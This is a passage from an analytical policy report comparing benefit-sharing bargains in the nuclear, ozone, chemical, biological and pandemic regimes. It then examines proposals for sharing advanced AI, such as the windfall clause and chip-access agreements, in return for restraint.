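Out of 100 countries with 4.1 projects each, about seven would start a weapons programme within ten years, compared with one or two out of 100 countries with 0.7 projects each. Even with this fivefold increase, the risk for any one country is small, though a supplier might reasonably worry about it because nuclear weapons are so destructive.

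Other TC projects had no such positive link with weapons programmes. This is good news for the IAEA, since most TC work has nothing to do with the fuel cycle. It is also weak evidence against the idea that countries with ambitious nuclear agencies simply get more TC, because those agencies would probably have asked for more of every kind.

The estimate is fragile, however. The data contain 13 weapons programmes, only ten of which began during the period, or one start for every 424 country-years. A rough rule among statisticians, which some consider too strict, is that a logit model needs about ten events for each factor in it. By that rule, Brown and Kaplow had enough starts to study one factor, but they also had to allow for the other reasons a country might want a bomb.

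An invented example shows how much can depend on a couple of countries. Suppose a tenth of the 4,241 country-years had many fuel-cycle projects, and four of the ten starts happened in those country-years. The yearly rate would be 0.94 percent with many projects and 0.16 percent without, a sixfold difference. If a historian then found that two of those four governments had begun work on a bomb before their projects arrived, those two starts would move to the other group, and the difference would fall to a little over twofold.

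### Did the help come first?

Brown and Kaplow tried to account for timing by comparing weapons programmes with the projects a country had one or three years earlier, so that help which arrived after a programme had begun could not count as its cause.

A lag cannot show whether a government already wanted a bomb when it asked for help. Ministries apply for IAEA projects well before the projects start, and leaders may think about a bomb for years before they give an order that historians can date. A three-year lag is a harder test than a one-year lag, because a government that asked for help with a bomb in mind would have had to plan further ahead. But weapons programmes often take a decade or more, and some governments do plan that far ahead. The longer lag also leaves out the most recent help, which may be what tempted a government to seek weapons.

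Most TC projects are small, so it is difficult to see how three or four of them could by themselves make a weapons programme five times as likely. Training and foreign contacts may matter more than their cost suggests, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that governments interested in nuclear weapons asked for more help with the fuel cycle.

Fuhrmann's own work on suppliers raises the same problem for his agreements. His dissertation found that countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, and that countries that had legally renounced the weapons were less likely to. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that suppliers use nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. So some of the help went to countries that faced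 an enemy and had some of the strongest reasons to want a bomb. Those countries might well have started weapons programmes at a higher rate even without help.

Kroenig went furthest in trying to compare similar cases. He matched each country-year with sensitive help to one without it, using wealth, industry, rivals, alliances, type of government and openness to trade. With this matching, the estimated effect grew to more than 13 times. But he could not match countries on how much their leaders wanted a bomb, and suppliers such as France or China would have had a fair idea of how much they did.

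He also looked only at the 18 countries that had a weapons programme at some point, which removes many of the governments with no interest in the bomb. Among these countries, the effect fell to a factor of a little over four. This is probably the more useful number, although the governments that most wanted a bomb may also have looked hardest for a supplier.

### Power reactors, detection and sanctions

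Miller asked whether countries that were running or building nuclear power stations were more likely to seek the bomb, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. He left out research reactors because many countries have one but never build a power station.

Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a nuclear power programme but never pursued nuclear weapons. Seven of them, including Ukraine and Slovakia, inherited their reactors at independence, and four never finished one. But the other 17, including Japan, Sweden and both Germanys, built their own power reactors.

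Another 17 countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid. The power programme came before the weapons programme in only five of them: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began, and historians disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after they had started on weapons.

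Working back from Miller's percentages gives the number of starts in each group:

| Country-years with | Starts | Country-years | Yearly chance of a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor running | 1 | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 14 | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| A power reactor running or under construction | 4 | 780 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 11 | 5,418 | 0.20% |

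Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. Including countries still building their first reactor makes the group two and a half times as likely as the rest to start one. Three countries' programmes are enough to reverse the result. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent range for the larger group is about 0.8 to 8 times, so these raw numbers are consistent with either a slight reduction in risk or a large increase.

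Miller then controlled for wealth and industry, because rich industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs. The difference in odds shrank from about 2.7 times to 1.4 times and was far from statistically significant. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He ran nine main models, with three measures of power programmes and different sets of controls. In seven, power reactors were associated with a lower risk, but none of the nine effects was clearly different from zero.

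These results are sensitive to whether Iran is included. Construction at Bushehr began in 1975 but had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq, so it is debatable whether Iran had a power programme then. When Miller dropped Iran from the simplest model, the chance of seeing an effect that large by luck alone rose from 9 to 26 percent.

The same thing happened when he looked at which weapons programmes succeeded. Four of the nine countries with power programmes got the bomb, as did three of the eight without. He counted North Korea among those without, although KEDO had briefly been building a power reactor there. Moving North Korea to the other group raises the success rate with a power programme from 44 to 50 percent and lowers the rate without one from 38 to 29 percent.

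He argues that the link is weak because a power programme, though it makes a bomb easier to build, also makes the attempt easier for other countries to detect and obstruct. A country with power reactors buys equipment abroad, employs scientists whom foreign intelligence agencies can watch, and usually has inspectors at its plants. In the 1970s the United States objected to planned exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In all five cases it stopped at least some of the exports or got the safeguards on them tightened.

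Governments that hid their programmes did better for a time. North Korea began building a reactor for plutonium in 1980. American intelligence did not notice it until 1982, and did not realise how well it suited plutonium production until 1984. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to make progress. Iraq instead pursued enrichment, largely unnoticed until the 1991 Gulf War.

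A power programme also gives a country more to lose. When Miller was writing, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government caught building a bomb therefore risks losing the fuel for its power stations. In the earlier model, a power programme raises *S*, but it also raises *q* and *L*, and Miller thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

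This argument is persuasive for a country that imports its fuel. It is weaker for India, which could run CIRUS on its own uranium, and for Iran, which used its need for reactor fuel to justify building an enrichment plant. The restraints also became stronger as suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards, so an average over 1954 to 2000 combines early years, when nuclear customers had little to fear, with later years, when they had considerably more to fear.

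Miller's and Fuhrmann's results can both be true. Research reactors and training could spread weapons while power stations do not, because a research reactor gives a country skills and perhaps plutonium, but no electricity supply that it would risk losing by seeking weapons.

### Yugoslavia's scientists

*Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) questions the assumption behind most of this research that recipients gain whatever suppliers give. People learn much of the skill in nuclear engineering only by doing the work, and suppliers often cannot or will not pass it on. Chinese technicians made a serious attempt to do so by staying in Pakistan until the enrichment plant ran, but most civil programmes offer much less help.

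Hymans also thinks that foreign help can make a country's scientists harder to control, which is a problem for a secret weapons project because it needs its best people to stay loyal for years. He borrows an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it, complain about it or stay loyal. A physicist who has worked at a laboratory abroad has friends there and may be able to get a job, which makes leaving easier and complaining less risky.

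His test case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when suppliers imposed very few controls. According to Hymans, its scientists used their foreign ties to challenge the regime or leave the country, which hastened the nuclear programme's collapse. If peaceful help reliably gave countries the ability to build a bomb, Yugoslavia should have been well on the way to one.

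One country is not enough to tell how common this is, and Yugoslavia's programme might have failed anyway. The argument also depends on scientists being able to leave. A government that does not let them travel can accept a reactor and keep its physicists. India did let many of its scientists train in the United States, yet still had enough talent to build a bomb. Hymans accepts that Atoms for Peace brought some countries closer to a weapon, but argues that it held others back.

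If foreign help ruined a weapons effort in Yugoslavia, the large datasets would not show it. Miller uses the political scientist Christopher Way's dates for weapons programmes, and Way judged that Yugoslavia considered nuclear weapons but never took major steps towards them. Miller's regressions therefore treat Yugoslavia as having no weapons programme, just like a country with no interest in the bomb.

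Some statistical work still supports Hymans. He reports that Philipp Bleek, who ran his own hazard models, could not confirm either Kroenig's or Fuhrmann's results. In some of Bleek's models, countries with civil nuclear help were significantly less likely to acquire the bomb. Bleek did not believe help could have this effect and suspected he had left out an important factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and was more willing to believe it.

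### What so few weapons programmes can establish

These studies cover largely the same small set of weapons programmes but date them differently. According to a review that Miller cites, statistical studies had reported more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation by 2016. About fifteen programme starts are too few to establish thirty separate causes, so some of those findings probably reflect only which factors the researchers tested and how they dated the programmes. Miller's failure to find an effect should also be treated with caution, because with so few starts he could easily have missed a moderate one.

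More years of data will not help much, because new weapons programmes are rare. The last new country in Way's list of programmes, which runs to 2009, is Syria in 2000. Better evidence would have to come from archives that show what leaders were discussing when they asked for a reactor or an IAEA project. Studying countries that were refused help for reasons unrelated to their interest in a bomb, such as a supplier's budget cut, would also help, because their ambitions should have been similar to those of the countries that received help.

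The case against sharing enrichment and reprocessing plants is strong even without the regressions, because those plants make bomb material and the histories of Israel and Pakistan show how much time a willing supplier can save. Many countries have had power stations for decades without trying to build a bomb, so power stations do not normally lead to weapons. The effect of research reactors, training and fuel-cycle projects is much harder to judge. The data are consistent with a moderate increase in danger, but also with no increase if the governments asking for help were those that already wanted a bomb.

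These studies provide even less evidence on whether sharing the benefits led countries to show restraint. They estimate the net effect of help, so restraint in one country can cancel out a greater risk of weapons in another. If the offer of reactors persuaded three governments to give up the bomb and helped three others to build it, the average effect would be close to zero, even though the policy had changed what six countries did.

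## Sharing in the chemical, biological and ozone treaties

The nuclear record is hard to interpret partly because so few countries tried to build a bomb. Almost every country once used the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and governments report each year how many tonnes they still use, so it is much easier to see which countries cut their use and when.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. Rich countries used most of them, but China and India expected to need many refrigerators, and neither would join. The original text offered developing countries a ten-year delay in meeting the limits and only vague promises of aid. In London in 1990, the members added the Multilateral Fund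 to provide aid. It was the first financial mechanism to come out of an international treaty, according to the NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*.

### What the Fund pays for and who decides

The Fund pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals, meaning the extra cost of making the same products without them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty's text on finance, requires richer members to contribute in proportion to what they pay into the UN's budget, on top of their other aid.

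Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $400,000 on new equipment, $50,000 on retraining and an extra $100,000 on the new coolant over an agreed transition period. The new machines save $30,000 in electricity. The incremental cost is 400,000 + 50,000 + 100,000 − 30,000, or $520,000, which the Fund could pay as a grant. If the owner also wants to double the factory's output, he has to pay for that himself. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* also includes patents, royalties and the early closure of plants that made the chemicals.

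An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides which costs the Multilateral Fund covers. If its members cannot agree, they vote, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore set terms or approve spending alone. Three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, though donors may spend up to 20 percent of their contributions on eligible projects of their own.

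Donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund from 1991 to 2025, the committee approved $4.49 billion and the Fund disbursed $3.90 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The projects removed 510,094 ODP tonnes, which are tonnes weighted by how much ozone a chemical destroys compared with a standard CFC. That is roughly $9 of approved money per weighted kilogram, but the figure is only a rough guide because the tonnage combines production and consumption, and some of the money went to chemicals that do not harm ozone.

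The sums are fairly modest. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) puts that year's approvals at $138.2 million for 101 countries, close to what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme spends in a year. But the IAEA spreads its money over many fields, while the Fund spends nearly all of its budget on getting countries to stop using a short list of chemicals.

### Payment by verified results

China's 2011 agreement was one of the largest, at $270 million. It covered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy less ozone than CFCs. Many factories had switched from CFCs to HCFCs, sometimes with the Fund's money. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, China had to limit its HCFC use to 18,865 ODP tonnes in 2013 and 2014 and cut it to 16,979 in 2015.

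The committee scheduled the money in yearly instalments. Before releasing one, it required that:

- China had kept within every limit so far, and an independent check had confirmed it;
- China had a working system of licences and quotas for HCFCs;
- inspectors had examined a random sample of at least 5 percent of the production lines that factories had converted that year;
- China had spent more than 20 percent of the previous instalment.

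If China missed a target, it lost its right to the next payment until it caught up, and the committee could also deduct a set amount for every kilogram of the shortfall. China also could not later ask for money to remove HCFCs above the agreed limits. Without that rule, a government could have let its factories expand and then charged the Fund for closing them.

Nearly half of the $270 million was due in 2011, two years before the first limit applied. Factories need new equipment before they can stop using the old chemicals, so some of the money had to be paid in advance. China could still lose the rest if it cheated, and in the earlier model that amount counts towards *L*, the loss a cheating state faces.

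The treaty also protects recipients from donors who fail to pay. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that cannot meet its obligations because it lacks money or technology can notify the other members. They must decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then they may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country. Article IV of the NPT gives recipients no comparable protection.

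### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty faced trade restrictions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and could not subsidise exports of CFC factories to them. A non-member could avoid the trade bans by proving that it obeyed the same limits as members.

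The bans reduced *V*, the value of going alone, so they gave countries more reason to join and to stay within the limits. South Korea, whose manufacturers depended on exports, joined in 1992. Members also considered banning products, such as circuit boards, that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. They decided customs officers could not enforce such a ban.

### Did the Fund do the work, or the substitutes?

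The best evidence that the Fund worked is that China and India joined the treaty once the Fund existed. Both had made aid a condition of joining. Donors set the first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The trade bans were taking effect at the same time, so the Fund may not be the only reason they joined. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and nearly all of them did.

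The rival explanation is that giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. Chemical companies developed replacements faster than most people expected, and some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or not clean them at all. Once rich countries had switched, manufacturers elsewhere would have had trouble buying CFC equipment, let alone selling CFC refrigerators abroad. On this view, the Fund mostly paid for changes that would have happened anyway.

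This is probably true of spray cans, where the replacement gas was often cheaper than CFCs. It is less convincing elsewhere. Russia could have bought the same substitutes as everyone else, but it was not eligible for the Fund, and in 1995 it told the other members that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. It closed its last CFC plants in 2000, after foreign donors paid for the closure. Russia's economy was in very poor shape, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that having substitutes on the market was not enough. Similarly, the use of HCFCs in developing countries kept growing for years after alternatives existed, until the treaty's limits began in 2013.

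The Fund was open to nearly all developing countries, so nobody can compare those that had access with similar ones that did not. Most likely, cheap substitutes made the bargain affordable and the Fund brought more countries into it sooner. The Fund's rules are consistent with this, since it deducts savings from what it pays and should pay little where the substitute is cheap.

Payments did not prevent all cheating. The Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within about a year. Air samples taken in other countries had revealed the cheating. This is a big advantage over nuclear inspection, which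 requires the suspected country to admit inspectors.

The monitoring still has gaps. Members met in Kigali in November 2026 and discussed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can explain. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked for more research, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

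The Fund now mainly helps countries use less of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced earlier chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, and a 2016 amendment limits them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and that almost all members have met their first targets.

Donors seem less generous than before. A technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but the members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. That is the smallest new contribution since the Fund's first three years, judging by the past budgets in TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates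 thought it was less than countries need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both promise the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes, in almost the same words as the NPT. Neither specifies an amount or who has to pay.

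Article XI of the chemical convention also forbids members from keeping restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with their obligations. Iran and some other developing countries argue that this rules out the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments have coordinated their export controls since 1985. The group's members reply that their controls fulfil another duty under the convention, never to help anyone make chemical weapons. The organisation that runs the convention offers courses, fellowships and laboratory equipment, including a yearly programme that has trained a few dozen chemists and engineers at a time since 2000. This help is useful, but it is unlikely to have persuaded any government to give up nerve gas.

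The convention has done well anyway. It has 193 members, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, although Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Members wanted a ban on weapons that most of them had no use for, and their chemical companies wanted to keep trading. Since 2000 the convention has barred members from trading a class of useful but risky chemicals with countries outside it. This trade pressure seems to have mattered more than Article XI.

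The biological convention has no inspectors or full organisation, only a support office with a handful of staff. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. Developing countries insisted that it also implement Article X, the promise of peaceful exchange, and several wanted it to curb the Australia Group. The draft therefore included a committee on cooperation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole text. Its negotiator said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work, company secrets and export controls at risk.

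The dispute over Article X was only one of several reasons for the failure, and perhaps not the main one. Biology is also very hard to inspect, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and quickly destroy the evidence. But the dispute gave each side something to withhold from the other. Developing countries had little reason to accept inspection without a firmer promise of help, and Western governments did not want to make a promise that others could use to challenge their export controls.

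Peaceful cooperation and verification are still negotiated together. In 2022 the members set up a working group that covers both and decides everything by consensus. In late 2024 its delegates discussed new bodies for cooperation and for scientific advice but could not agree to create them. Cooperation was the easier subject because the funding would have been voluntary, but any delegation could hold it up over a dispute on another subject.

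When the group met again in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned it that artificial intelligence could dramatically increase the biological threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, which may well be right but gives the delegates more to agree on.

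### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Poorer countries often have influenza virus samples that rich countries need, whereas in the nuclear and ozone agreements they ask rich countries for technology. Vaccine makers have to know which viruses are circulating, and the World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network of laboratories that collects samples from around the world. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending its samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford.

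The WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries promise to share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use the network pay half of its running costs, which the WHO set at $28 million a year. A vaccine maker that wants samples also signs a contract and picks at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at an affordable price.

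The payments have helped countries improve their laboratories and flu surveillance. Nobody knows whether the vaccine would arrive, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts bind companies, but in a pandemic the government of the country where the factory is located might forbid exports or seize the vaccine.

A second weakness is that the contracts depend on physical samples. In January 2020, companies that did not yet have any samples of the virus started designing COVID-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence that scientists had posted online. A company that can work from a public sequence has less reason to sign a contract to get a sample.

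The pandemic agreement the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025 is supposed to extend the bargain to other diseases. The goal is to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests that participating manufacturers produce in a pandemic, at least half of it donated. But the members left the detailed rules to an annex on sharing pathogens, and countries cannot sign the agreement until that is finished.

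The countries negotiating the pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems, both with binding contracts. The proposals differ on who would hold the samples and sequence data, and on when a user would start to owe something. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with the WHO negotiating the rest company by company. The countries that would receive benefits prefer complete contracts, presumably because they have learned to distrust promises that leave the details for later.

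Letting anyone download a pathogen's genetic sequence freely helps scientists work faster, but it leaves the country that supplied the sequence with nothing to trade. If users must register and accept terms first, that country keeps some leverage, but research may slow down when it is most urgent. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO* that September's talks ended without consensus, although delegates saw some convergence. Negotiators met again in November and reaffirmed the new deadline of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

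### Why the ozone bargain worked better

| Arrangement | Benefit offered | Cost of staying out or cheating | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $4.49 billion approved since 1991 | Trade bans; loss of later payments | CFC use almost ended |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Training, equipment and easier trade | Trade limits and inspection | Declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Scattered cooperation projects | Very little | Wide membership, no verification |
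| Influenza framework | $28 million a year and promised vaccine | Companies can lose access to samples | Money paid, vaccine promise untested |

The Montreal Protocol can pay for results because cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals can be measured in tonnes. There is no comparable measure for the "fullest possible exchange" called for in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Each ozone payment also benefits the donors directly by reducing a chemical that harms them wherever it escapes, whereas a government that pays for another country's biology laboratory under Article X gets mostly goodwill.

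Sharing is also easier because the aid is nearly useless for the forbidden activity. A factory that has switched to a new coolant is no better at making CFCs, so *S* in the earlier model is close to zero, which is not true of a reactor, a biology laboratory or an advanced AI system. The committee can hand out equipment without worrying much about who receives it.

The Fund succeeded partly because of circumstances that better rules can't reproduce. Governments never thought their survival depended on CFCs, and giving them up cost a few billion dollars spread over more than thirty years. The same instalments and inspections would have had much less influence on North Korea in 2002. They are more likely to work where a country wants the benefit, has no strong security reason to refuse the terms, and would find it expensive to switch without help.

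## Designs for sharing advanced AI, 2018–2026

Companies promised to share advanced AI before governments did. In April 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published a charter whose first principle was "broadly distributed benefits", as Dennis and colleagues note. OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But the charter gave no amounts or dates, so its promise to distribute benefits was about as hard to enforce as Article IV of the NPT.

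A year later OpenAI made the promise more concrete by capping its investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they had put in, and a non-profit would get the rest. A $10 million investment could thus return $1 billion before the non-profit received anything from it. The arrangement was meant to benefit all of humanity, but it gave the public no contract to enforce. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps and became a public benefit corporation, with the non-profit holding about a quarter of the shares. The non-profit now gains even if returns stay below the old caps, but it has lost its claim to everything above them.

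### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a contract that a company would sign while its profits were still modest, agreeing to give away a rising share if they became enormous. The contract would be with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on.

The payment depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, as with income tax. In one of their examples, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

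| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each. If only the poorest 700 million received it, roughly the number who live in extreme poverty today, each would get about $700. The choice of recipients matters at least as much as the rates. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money equally among countries, divide it by population, or give it to the poorest first.

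At today's profits the clause would raise very little. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company earning $200 billion would pay 1 percent of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million. The 20 percent rate would start at $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has earned in a year.

The high threshold helps to make the clause legal. A company's directors have to act in its interests, and they can easily defend a pledge that will probably never cost much and that earns goodwill from employees, customers and governments. That defence gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, so companies would have to sign well before they expect one. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues knew of no AI company other than OpenAI whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold.

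The clause might reduce inequality, but because recipients would owe nothing in return, it would give no government a reason to hold back from dangerous AI.

### Computing power, models or money

Dennis and colleagues describe three routes for sharing AI: supplying the resources needed to develop it, giving access to finished systems, and passing on the financial proceeds. The options within each route differ a lot, and the ratings here are approximate:

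| What the supplier shares | Cost to the supplier | Added danger | Can the supplier take it back? | Independence for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | High | High, if there are enough to train a leading model | Hardly | High, until the chips are out of date |
| Cloud computing | High, but adjustable | Lower, because the provider can check large jobs | Yes | Limited |
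| Data and training for engineers | Moderate | Usually low | No | High |
| Hosted models | Rises with use | Lower, because the provider can block some misuse | Yes, at once | Low |
| Open weights | Low, once the model exists | High, if the model is dangerous | No | High, with enough computing power |
| Money | Whatever the donor gives | Low | Only future payments | High |

Sharing resources does the most for a country that wants to build its own AI, but each resource is of limited use without the others. A government with a new data centre still needs engineers who know how to use it, and those engineers may move abroad. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India were still there.

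Access to an existing model is cheaper than developing one. A farmers' organisation can build an advice service on a hosted model, but if the provider withdraws the model, the service stops. With open weights, the organisation can keep the service running and adapt the model to a local language, although it has to pay for the computers.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on clean water. Companies could give it out directly, or governments could tax AI profits and spend the revenue on aid. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Its payments would rise with the companies' profits, so they would probably be largest when AI was replacing the most workers.

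### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues raise five difficulties that apply to all of these options. One is that sharing may be redundant, because AI is already spreading through the market and prices are falling fast. But the market doesn't reach everyone. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so a cheaper subscription would not help them.

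Sharing may also be intractable. It needs governments or companies to give up money, and their record is poor. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but only five of the 31 that Dennis and colleagues counted exceeded it in 2023. Donors would also be hard to coordinate, since a recipient may need electricity, internet connections, chips and engineers from different donors at about the same time.

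The added risk comes partly from misuse, for instance by someone who wants help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It also comes from competition, because if sharing creates more companies at the frontier, each may face more pressure to cut its safety tests short. Researchers disagree about whether sharing would slow an AI race or intensify it.

Sharing can also conflict with a supplier's other aims. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips for security reasons, and chips sent abroad are not available to its own companies. If losing those chips slowed the leading developers, it could delay new medicines that poor countries also need. As AI becomes more important to national power, governments are likely to become less willing to share it, although other countries will want it more.

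Finally, a supplier can use sharing for coercion by restricting a trade that would otherwise have gone ahead, then offering to lift the restriction in return for concessions. The Biden administration designed its "diffusion rule" on chip exports partly to provide leverage for deals with individual countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The National Institute for Public Policy recounts that the Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Lifting such a restriction would not count as benefit sharing as defined earlier.

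### Access in return for restraint

Several researchers have proposed using this leverage openly, through an international agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined four bodies: one to assess the science, one to set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, one to conduct safety research, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Atoms for Peace, proposed a club of countries led by the United States and its democratic allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both promote a technology and police it, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT.

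| | Frontier AI Collaborative | Chips for Peace | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members get | Suitable AI models, training and infrastructure | A choice of cheaper models, computing power, training or cash | The right to import the best chips, and some help with skills and infrastructure |
| Who pays | Member states and development funds, with companies as partners | The states that gain most from AI | Buyers pay for the chips; the budget for the rest is open |
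| Who qualifies | Countries that AI companies serve badly, perhaps only if they accept the rules | Most states willing to accept the whole package | States whose regulation the agency has certified |
| What they do in return | Perhaps regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use | Regulate frontier AI and keep dangerous systems from non-members | Check the largest training runs and track their chips |
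| Who enforces it | The standards body, if it has the power to monitor | Inspectors, other members and American intelligence; cheats risk expulsion | The agency checks; exporting states withhold chips |

Ho and colleagues compare the Collaborative to Gavi, which pools donors' money to buy vaccines for poor countries, and to the IAEA's fuel bank. Gavi's approach suits a Collaborative meant to help people. A Collaborative meant to give countries a reason to accept restrictions is much harder to design, because its AI models would have to be better than what those countries could get elsewhere, and such models are likely to be the most dangerous to spread. Ho and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest strict controls on where the model weights may go, but these would also limit what members could do with the models.

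O'Keefe, who also led the work on the windfall clause, saw a similar danger. A country that received chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them, much as India kept CIRUS. Some of the possible benefits he lists are safer. A supplier can withdraw subsidised access to a hosted model. It can't recover cash it has already paid, but cash alone can't train models. In the model described earlier, hosted access increases *L*, the loss from cheating, and keeps *S*, the help to a forbidden programme, fairly low.

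O'Keefe's and Belfield's designs both rely on the threat of cutting off a country's supply of chips. O'Keefe relied on the dominance of the United States and its allies, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, with a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, making 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Belfield estimates that the controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. He argues that the controlled chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them obsolete, so a country would have to stay in good standing to keep up. Chips are therefore more like reactor fuel, which has to be resupplied, than like a reactor.

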